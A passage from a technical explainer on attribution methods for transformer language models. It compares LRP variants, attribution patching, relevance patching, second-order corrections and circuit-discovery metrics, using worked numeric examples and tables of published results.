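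The same study compared the two versions of LRP on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. To get the leave-one-out effects, You and colleagues hid one token at a time from the attention heads and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. The table gives each method's correlation with those effects and the area between its perturbation curves.

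| Method | SST: correlation | SST: area | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP matched the effects of removing single tokens much better, while AttnLRP was slightly ahead, by 0.04, on the perturbation curves. That lead means little, because changing the attention rules only in BERT's last layer raised AttnLRP's area from 0.83 to 0.91. On IMDB the two methods nearly tied, with CP-LRP a little ahead on both measures.

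The last row shows that the two measures test different things. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gave less than half the area of either version of LRP. If a reviewer criticizes a film in five places, deleting one of them may barely change the prediction, so leave-one-out gives all five low scores. A method that ranks all five highly does better when the test removes them together. The IMDB curves also removed tokens in blocks of 16, which may account for part of the gap. So a low correlation with leave-one-out is a serious fault in a method meant to predict single removals, but it does not prove that the ranking is poor.

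You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with CP-LRP's in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than changing all 12 did. Changing the first five raised it only to 0.26. Among single-layer changes, changing the tenth layer gave the highest correlation, 0.32. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results only partly support this. Changing the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the highest correlation there, 0.30, while changing the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20.

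The experiment also does not show that the softmax is the cause, because switching to CP-LRP both stops relevance from entering the softmax and doubles the share that goes to the values. Separating these effects would require a version that changes only one of them.

You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a small linear-attention network, with one set of LRP rules, and that hiding tokens may produce inputs unlike the training data. BERT also lacks gated MLPs, which contribute to AttnLRP's lead on Llama 2. Even on BERT, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP in the grammar benchmark by Arras et al. The SST result is good evidence against treating AttnLRP's scores as estimates of single-token effects in BERT, but it doesn't settle which version is better for current language models.

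### Adding a constant to every attention logit

There is a more direct argument against the softmax rule. As the earlier one-head example showed, adding a constant to every attention logit moves AttnLRP's relevance between the logits without changing the head's output. If a head's output $o$ is also its relevance, and its values are single numbers, the rules assign logit $\ell_i$ the amount

$$R(\ell_i)=\tfrac12\,\ell_i\,a_i\,(v_i-o).$$

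The factor $a_i(v_i-o)$ is the slope of the output with respect to that logit, and it depends only on the weights and values. The problem is that the softmax rule multiplies this slope by $\ell_i$. Arras and colleagues prove that the rule is gradient times input, and here the size of the input is arbitrary.

The same head, with values of 4 and −4, shows how far the scores can move. Its weights are 0.75 and 0.25 in every row of this table:

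| Constant added | Logits | Output | Relevance of the logits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 and 0 | 2 | 0.82 and 0 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 11.1 and 10 | 2 | 8.32 and −7.50 | 0.82 |
| −10 | −8.9 and −10 | 2 | −6.68 and 7.50 | 0.82 |

A check on conservation would notice nothing, because the total never changes.

Such constants occur in real models. In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) writes out an attention head in which every key includes the same bias vector $b$. The logit for token $j$ is then $q\cdot(k_j+b)=q\cdot k_j+q\cdot b$, and the last term is the same for every token. BERT has such key biases. The ε-rule assigns that term's share of the relevance to the bias, so the distortion affects the scores of the logits and keys but not the tokens' scores.

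The token scores would change if the same constant came from an entry that all the tokens' vectors share. With a constant of 10, the first token's total score for its value and key would rise from 1.9 to 5.7, and the second token's would fall from −0.5 to −4.3. Two models could therefore give the same output for every prompt but receive very different token scores, only because they store a constant in different places.

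The constant changes the effect of removing a token if removal means setting the token's embedding to zero, since that removes the constant too. Removing the first token would then lower the output by almost 6 instead of 4. But the effect can never exceed 6, while the score keeps growing in proportion to the constant. CP-LRP avoids this problem because it propagates no relevance to the logits.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows a similar weakness at the output of an image classifier. Adding the same quantity to every class score left the probabilities unchanged but greatly changed a heatmap calculated from the scores. Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids this problem.

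### Scores that ignore the later layers

A method can conserve relevance and still produce an explanation that doesn't depend on which output it is meant to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed this in *When Explanations Lie* for the $z^+$-rule, which sends relevance only along positive contributions. Under this rule, each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares.

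Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. A sends 80% of its relevance to the A below it and 20% to the B below it, while B sends 40% to A and 60% to B. One layer down, the split between A and B is 80 to 20 if all the relevance starts at A, and 40 to 60 if it all starts at B. Ten layers down, both splits are close to two thirds to one third and differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Every step conserves relevance, yet the result hardly depends on where the relevance started.

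Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices behave this way under mild conditions. In two standard image networks, such methods produced almost identical pictures whether they explained the correct class or a random one. Randomising the later layers, which changes the network's decisions, barely changed the pictures. A later analysis, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), concludes that such attributions represent the input information a network uses, not scores for the inputs.

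This result does not apply to AttnLRP or CP-LRP as researchers use them on language models, because their linear layers follow the ε-rule, which keeps negative contributions. Without its stabiliser and biases, that rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and Sixt and colleagues found that its scores did not converge. It is less clear whether the result applies to image transformers, because most of their linear layers follow the γ-rule, which approaches the $z^+$-rule as $\gamma$ grows. Keeping some negative relevance may not be enough to prevent convergence, since a rule that weighted positive contributions twice as heavily as negative ones still converged in the tests. The same arithmetic affects attention rollout and ALTI, which multiply matrices of non-negative shares across layers.

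In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found another way to make the $z^+$-rule assign relevance to the wrong inputs. They took a classifier that could use only one part of an image and added two neurons that summed the activations from the other parts, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two neurons cancelled each other, so the output did not change, but nearly all the relevance moved to parts of the image that could not affect the output.

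Suppose the part in use contributes 2 and the new, unused neurons contribute 10 and −10. The $z^+$-rule gives the unused neurons 10/12, or 83%, of the relevance. The proportional rule gives them shares that cancel exactly. The γ-rule with $\gamma=1$ still gives them 71%, so this objection applies to the rules for image transformers.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

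A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Let $f(x)=x$, and let $g$ rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.5 at $x=0.5$, then fall to 1 at $x=1$. Both functions increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But decreasing the input slightly lowers $f$ and raises $g$. The score reflects the total change from the baseline and does not show the direction of the local effect.

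The theorem generalises this to model classes, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough to include such functions. Across all the models in the class, someone who uses only the score to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight ordinary datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

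The theorem doesn't apply directly to LRP, which Bilodeau and colleagues did not test. Their definition of an attribution method assumes that scores depend only on the model's function, while LRP's scores also depend on how the network computes that function. In a ReLU network without biases, the proportional rule's scores do reveal the local slope, since each score is the slope times a known input. This is only partly true in transformers, where both versions of LRP replace some of the true slopes. As with the three-number product, though, constraining what the scores add up to doesn't ensure that they show what happens when an input changes.

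*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit: when features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so no single ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters little for explaining one transformer with fixed weights, but more for drawing conclusions about the data that should hold after retraining.

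### Merging operations before dividing relevance

Researchers who work with image networks already have a partial remedy for implementation dependence, called canonisation. Before applying LRP, they merge batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, into the preceding layer, so that equivalent networks have the same form. You et al. suggest doing the same with larger blocks of attention, but leave developing a method to future work.

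Treating both multiplications as one operation corrects the proportions of the scores in the three-number product. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be introduced then gives each input a score of 8, however the network groups them. Each score is still only a third of the input's leave-one-out effect. In linear attention, the same treatment would split each term's relevance equally, with one third each to the query, key and value.

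An ordinary attention head can serve as a single block too. In the head with values of 4 and −4, attending to both tokens gives an output of 2, attending only to the first gives 4, and attending only to the second gives −4. Let the output be zero if the head attends to neither. Averaging over the two orders gives the tokens scores of

$$\tfrac12\,(4+6)=5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\,(-4-2)=-3.$$

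The scores of 5 and −3 add up to 2, and adding a constant to the logits does not change them. The actual effects of blocking attention to each token are 6 and −2, so both scores are off by 1. No pair of scores that adds up to 2 could have a smaller maximum error. CP-LRP's scores of 3 and −1 are off by 3 and 1, respectively.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tokens, so a practical version would need an approximation. Merging also removes the separate scores for queries, keys and values. Merging the whole network into one block would give only Shapley values for the inputs and no information about the inside of the model.

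### Explaining the function or the mechanism

Another reply is that a method meant to explain a network's internal computation shouldn't be required to satisfy implementation invariance. Achtibat and colleagues describe LRP as this kind of method, one that follows the flow of activations in reverse.

The product example supports this argument for the intermediate steps. A network that computes $(2\times3)\times4$ contains a neuron with the value 6, and one that computes $2\times(3\times4)$ contains a neuron with the value 12. An account of the mechanism should describe those neurons differently. An experimenter can confirm the difference by raising each neuron's value by 1, which adds 4 to the output of the first network and 2 to the output of the second.

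The argument does not justify the different scores for the inputs. In the first network, the 4 scores twice as much as the 2, but setting either input to zero, or cutting its connection to the neuron it feeds, reduces the output to zero. Doubling one input also has the same effect as doubling the other. The scores differ only because the half-rule halves the relevance at each multiplication, and the 2 passes through two multiplications while the 4 passes through one. Anyone can count those multiplications by looking at the network, without computing relevance.

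The order of operations in a standard transformer is fixed, so AttnLRP doesn't produce two competing sets of scores for the same model. But the half-rule still gives values twice as much relevance as queries or keys because of where they enter the computation. Testing whether that ratio matches their causal importance requires intervening on the queries, keys and values themselves.

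## Scoring internal components with relevance patching

Intervening on queries, keys, values and other internal activations is the most direct way to measure their causal importance, but the number of runs grows with the number of components. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons. Researchers also patch edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so patching each one on 100 prompts would take more than three million runs.

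Relevance patching (RelP) estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It modifies an older shortcut called attribution patching.

### A straight-line estimate of patching

Suppose a component has activation $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, and let $M$ be the model's output score, such as a logit difference, as a function of that activation alone. Inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run changes the score by $M(a')-M(a)$. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, replaces $M$ with a straight line that has the same slope at $a$:

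$$M(a')-M(a)\approx(a'-a)\cdot\nabla M(a).$$

Running the model once on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients. Each score is then a single dot product, computed like gradient times input but with the change in activation in place of the input.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) checked these estimates on a Python documentation completion task, using a model small enough to patch every edge. The estimates explained little of the variation in the true effects ($R^2=0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took as a sign that the estimates are roughly twice the true effects. But an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about one half even if the estimates and true effects had the same spread.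 They found better evidence of overestimation by gradually moving the activation of an outlying edge from its clean to its corrupted value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change predicted too large a total change.

The estimate also fails completely for some output scores, such as the commonly used KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so its slope at that point is zero, and the estimate is zero for every component. RelP has the same problem because its backward pass starts from the same slope.

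In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP* to address two causes of error: the slope of the attention softmax can poorly predict the effect of large changes, and gradient contributions can cancel each other out. Zhang and Wang implemented it from the published description and tested it on Pythia-410M. Their version reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but for MLP neurons only from 35.2% to 33.8%.

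### Replacing the gradient with a relevance coefficient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but change the slope. LRP assigns a component the relevance $a\cdot\rho(a)$, where the coefficient $\rho(a)$ is what the backward pass produces when LRP's altered slopes replace the true ones. The RelP score is

$$(a'-a)\cdot\rho(a).$$

If the corrupted activation is zero, this is simply the component's ordinary relevance with a minus sign.

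Normalising a single number shows how LRP's coefficient differs from the gradient. Let $y=n/|n|$, which is 1 for any positive $n$ and −1 for any negative $n$. The function is flat at $n=3$, so its gradient there is 0. LRP instead treats the divisor as fixed at 3, which gives a coefficient of $1/3$.

| New value of $n$ | True change in $y$ | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
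| 3.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Patching to −3 reverses the sign but keeps the size the same, so the fixed divisor is still correct and RelP gives the exact answer. Patching to 6 doubles the size, which real normalisation would cancel out, but RelP, with its divisor fixed, wrongly predicts an increase. For whole vectors, a fixed divisor also gives the exact change when the patch preserves the vector's length, even if the direction changes.

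The middle row shows an advantage of the gradient. For a smooth function, the gradient's relative error approaches zero as the patch gets smaller, unless the gradient itself is zero. RelP has no such guarantee. It is less accurate for small changes but is intended to be more accurate for large ones.

The half-rule for gated MLPs has a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, a gate of 0.5 multiplied a second branch of 4 to give 2. If a patch sets both to zero, the half-rule correctly predicts a fall of 2, while the gradient predicts 4. If a patch sets only one to zero, the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 2, while the half-rule predicts 1. But patching any component below the MLP will usually change both branches, which favours the half-rule.

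Some errors remain under either method. If a ReLU neuron receives −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, the patch raises its activation from 0 to 2. Both methods predict no change, because the ReLU's slope and its ratio of output to input are zero at −1.

### The indirect-object experiment

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification, the recipient-naming task from the LTP tests, with sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a book to". They built 100 pairs of prompts from templates. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names and kept every other token the same. The output score was the logit difference between the two names. They applied activation patching, attribution patching and RelP to the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models, and measured how well each estimate correlated with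 the true patching effects.

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
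| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gains were for MLP outputs, where the average correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.93. In GPT-2 large it rose from 0.006, which is no better than guessing, to 0.956. For attention outputs, most of the improvement came from GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B. In the other six models, attribution patching already averaged 0.95, and RelP added about 0.01. Attribution patching did slightly better only in GPT-2 small.

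This pattern fits Nanda's explanation that attribution patching does badly on the residual stream because patches there are large and pass through LayerNorm. He also singled out the first MLP of GPT-2 small, which acts as an extension of the embedding and responds to patches in a strongly nonlinear way. RelP's estimates for that MLP were much closer to the true effects than attribution patching's were.

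RelP's results are weakest on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 mean that it explained only 30% to 39% of the variance. The low end is only slightly above the 27% that Syed and colleagues found for plain attribution patching, though they scored edges in a different model. Because the test included only one model of this size, it is hard to tell whether RelP gets worse with scale or whether its rules suit Qwen2-7B badly.

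The high correlations for the smaller models are good evidence that RelP finds the most important components, but not that its scores are the right size. A few components with very large effects can also dominate the correlations.

RelP's success here came from better slopes in the layers outside attention, and cannot be due to conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated MLPs, but no special rule for attention. Relevance therefore passed through the softmax and the products around it with the true slopes, which can double the total relevance at each product and so break conservation.

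Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that relevance patching requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, which attribution patching does not. They tested it only on small and medium-sized models, on single-token predictions and on tasks with a ready-made second prompt for comparison.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep the true gradient and add information about how it changes. With $\delta=a'-a$, a Taylor expansion gives

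$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The first term is attribution patching. The second measures how the output curves along the direction of the patch. Software can calculate it without building the whole matrix, by differentiating the gradient's dot product with $\delta$ in an extra backward pass.

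For example, in the attention head from earlier sections, with values of 4 and −4, lowering the first logit from $\ln3$ to 0 reduces the output from 2 to 0. The gradient estimate of this change is −1.65, and adding the second-order term makes it −2.10. Dividing the patch into two equal steps and applying the second-order correction to each gives −2.03. RelP as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it would give −1.65 here too, because it keeps the softmax's true slope.

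Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature came from the rest of the network rather than from the activation function of the neuron being patched. The two measures of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had almost no correlation (0.04). A correction based only on the neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

With the full correction, the median error for GPT-2 small's attention heads fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, and for its residual stream from 42.1% to 14.2%. For the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 45.6% to 15.7%. Like the RelP experiment, these figures show that attribution patching is fairly accurate for attention but inaccurate for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

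The errors are larger for the components that matter most. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
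| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and makes the estimate worse. On factual prompts, even five steps barely help. Curvature cannot fully explain the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to each head separately. This estimate should approach the exact patching effect as the steps get finer, but on indirect-object prompts with Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

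Such errors can mislead researchers. For example, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect of the model's 144 heads on indirect-object prompts. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. The head in layer 4 scores 1.32, well above their warning threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Computing the score already requires the second-order term, so flagging components first doesn't save the computation needed for a one-step correction.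 The score is more useful for deciding which components to correct in several steps or actually patch.

Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so no direct test shows which method is more accurate. The normalisation example suggests that RelP and the second-order correction fail in different cases. Moving $n$ from 3 to −3 changes $y$ by −2, but the function is flat on both sides of zero, so its second derivative at 3 is also zero and the corrected estimate is still 0. The correction relies on the output changing smoothly along the whole path of the patch, and here it jumps. RelP handles this case exactly but does not account for the curvature of the softmax, which the second-order correction handles well unless the head is nearly saturated. The two methods could in principle be combined.

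### Learning an order of importance

*Matryoshka attribution* drops the attempt to approximate single patches. Its method learns an ordering of components such that, for any number $k$, keeping the top $k$ and patching the rest preserves the model's behaviour as well as possible. All components start with a score of zero. Each training step then does the following:

1. Choose a random $k$ and a pair of prompts.
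2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt with every component's activation set to a mixture of its own computed value and its value from the corrupted prompt, according to its weight.
4. Measure how well the model still prefers the clean answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

The method is named after its nested sets of components. With the simplest training procedure, the first step produces, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because they measure each component's effect while patching every other component by an amount that depends on the current scores.

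The paper compares this method with RelP on MIB, a benchmark for finding circuits. The test keeps the highest-ranked components, patches all the others and measures what fraction of the full model's logit difference remains. The first score in the table is the area under the curve of this fraction against the share of components kept, up to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25. The second score, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the partial model still gives the right answer the higher logit, averaged over set sizes with more weight on small sets. Both scores are averages over 12 pairs of model and task from the validation data.

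| Method | Area under curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned order | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Activation patching, corrupted into clean | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| RelP, true slopes in attention | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| RelP, constant attention weights | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Activation patching, clean into corrupted | 0.28 | 0.06 |

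The version of RelP with true slopes in attention matches Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiment. It beat attribution patching on average but was far behind the learned order, which also won on all 12 pairs in the separate test data. RelP's scores varied widely between models. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object prompts, it scored 1.41, close to activation patching's 1.55 and far above attribution patching's 0.25. On the same task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored 0.25, no better than a random order, and it was not much better on Llama's addition and subtraction problems.

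AttnLRP did not have these failures. It uses the same rules as RelP for the other layers but also applies the half-rule to the products in attention, so the half-rule appears to account for the difference between 0.85 and 1.32. The half-rule was a weakness for predicting the effect of removing single inputs, but it may help here because the benchmark patches many components at once, so queries, keys and values change together.

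The learned order's lead also depends on the measure. Training rewards a large logit difference, which the area under the curve also measures. As in the LTP tests, a partial model can outscore the full one by leaving out components that oppose the answer, so a score of 2.06 does not show that the partial model is a faithful copy. On compactness, which gives no credit for exaggerating the answer, the learned order was only slightly ahead of integrated gradients and AttnLRP.

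The learned scores also have a narrower use than RelP's. They rank components for a whole task rather than explaining a single prompt, and only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 2 does not predict a change of 2 in the logit. Training took 500 steps for whole heads and MLP blocks and 5,000 for individual neurons, while RelP needs no training.

### What agreement with single patches leaves out

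Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use activation patching as the ground truth in their experiment, but it scored 1.15 at best in the MIB comparison, below both AttnLRP and integrated gradients. An estimate that matched it perfectly would have scored no higher. Activation patching falls short because it patches one component at a time, which does not show how components work together.

RelP and single-component patching can score redundant components differently. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to an output that cannot exceed 1. Patching either one to 0 changes nothing, but patching both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Activation patching and attribution patching both give each component a score of 0, so a researcher who kept only high-scoring components would discard both. RelP instead uses an LRP coefficient, which here is the output of 1 divided by the total input of 2. Multiplying this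 coefficient by each component's change of −1 gives a score of −0.5. These scores are wrong for single patches, but they add up to −1, the true effect of patching both components. RelP would therefore score lower on a test of correlation with single-patch effects.

Conversely, restoring one component achieves nothing when the behaviour needs several at once. This probably explains why patching clean activations into a corrupted run did little better than ordering components at random. Attribution patching and RelP, as defined above, start from the clean run, where all the supporting components are in place.

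In the second-order expansion, patching components $i$ and $j$ together adds the interaction term $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$, which depends on both changes. Zhang and Wang's correction for a single component omits these terms, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Their faster version calculates one Hessian product for all components together. That product mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions, so it no longer isolates the effect of patching that component alone.

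These differences may explain why two studies disagree about GIM, another method that changes the backward rules. When Zhang and Wang compared scores for individual attention heads with activation patching, GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In the MIB comparison, it scored 1.31, nearly three times attribution patching's score. The MIB test patches many components together and includes MLP blocks. *Matryoshka attribution* finds that the weaker gradient methods rank MLP blocks poorly, but that their rankings of attention heads largely agree with the learned order.

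The choice of second prompt affects how accurate the estimates are, as well as what the patch means. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had a median error of 7.4% when Zhang and Wang replaced one token at random, 16.1% when they took activations from an unrelated prompt and 18.3% when they set activations to zero. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object prompts, the error was 13.2% with zeros and 4.9% with activations from another prompt.

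The evidence on this point is thin for RelP, because the prompts in each pair of the indirect-object experiment differed only in that two names were swapped. Such a swap probably changes the direction of the model's hidden vectors more than their length, which is when a fixed divisor works best. Unrelated prompts could also change the length, as in the step from 3 to 6, and RelP's advantage over attribution patching might then be smaller.

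## Building a circuit for one task from relevance scores

Relevance scores show which components matter for a task but not how they work together. A circuit specifies a small set of components and connections that is supposed to produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. Researchers can test this by removing the rest and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### From scores to a subgraph

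The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the nodes. They can be attention heads, MLP neurons, or features that a separately trained network has learned to pick out of the activations. The same neuron at two token positions usually counts as two nodes.
2. Score every node on a set of prompts for the task, for example with RelP.
3. Keep the $k$ nodes with the highest scores.
4. Score the edges between those nodes and drop the weak ones.
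5. Ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still performs the task.

For the fourth step, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, estimate how much of the output passes along each edge. If $R_t$ is the relevance of target neuron $t$, $a_t$ is its activation and $R_{s\to t}$ is the part of that activation that came from source neuron $s$, the edge carries

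$$\text{flow}_{s\to t}=\frac{R_{s\to t}}{a_t}\,R_t.$$

If a target neuron has an activation of 4 and contributes 0.8 to the output, a source neuron that accounts for 3 of the 4 has a flow of $\tfrac34\times0.8=0.6$. The backward pass stops at any MLP between the two neurons, so the flow measures only direct influence. Influence through a third neuron then appears on that neuron's own edges.

### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

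Two ratios summarise the final test. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's average output score, such as a logit difference, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every node ablated. Let $m(C)$ be the score when only the circuit's nodes remain intact, and $m(\overline C)$ the score when only the circuit's nodes are ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

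A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. (The completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores, is a different property.)

Suppose that after "The parents" a model's logit for "are" is 5 higher than its logit for "is", and that this gap falls to 1 when every node is ablated. If the gap is 4.6 when everything outside the circuit is ablated, faithfulness is $(4.6-1)/(5-1)=0.9$. If the gap is 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is $(1.4-1)/(5-1)=0.1$.

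Neither ratio is enough alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) describes circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The table applies this to a behaviour that depends on two components, A and B, when the proposed circuit contains only A.

| How A and B combine | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| AND: both are necessary | 0 | 0 |
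| ADDER: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR case, the circuit has perfect faithfulness even though it misses B. In the AND case, it has perfect completeness even though A does nothing on its own.

Both ratios also average over prompts before dividing, so errors on different prompts can cancel. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, the baseline is 0, and the circuit gives 8 on one prompt and 0 on the other, faithfulness is 1.

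### Agreement circuits in Llama and Pythia

Arora and colleagues tested the procedure on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it. The prompts in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and some include a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its mean.

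With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match this and took ten backward passes per prompt pair, while RelP took one. The circuit's nodes did not include attention heads, which kept running throughout, so the result shows only that very few MLP neurons matter when attention is intact.

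Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had gotten quite different results on three of the same sentence types in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of a neuron. Arora and colleagues score the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function. They point out that earlier comparisons scored the entries of the MLP's output vector. In Llama, a single active neuron can affect all 4,096 of those entries. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output entries in both Llama and Gemma-2-2B.

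RelP did not always improve on integrated gradients. For sparse autoencoder features in Llama, it gave no improvement in the residual stream and only a slight one in the MLP outputs. In Pythia, its feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, but it did better on neurons, and on features when the circuit left out the error nodes for attention and MLPs.

Error nodes exist because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector $x$ imperfectly:

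$$x=\sum_i f_i d_i+\varepsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $\varepsilon$ is what the features miss. The error node carries $\varepsilon$. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged Pythia's performance, so the features had missed something that the model needed. An error node also counts as one node although it can hold a whole vector of unexplained information, which makes feature circuits look simpler than they are.

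Arora and colleagues then tested the edges among Llama's top 1,000 neurons, which can have up to 500,000 connections between them. RelP with direct influence only did best, reaching more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. But the test removed a neuron from the circuit only when it had lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. The result therefore shows that the edge scores help to select neurons, but not whether each remaining edge is real.

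### A benchmark for circuits

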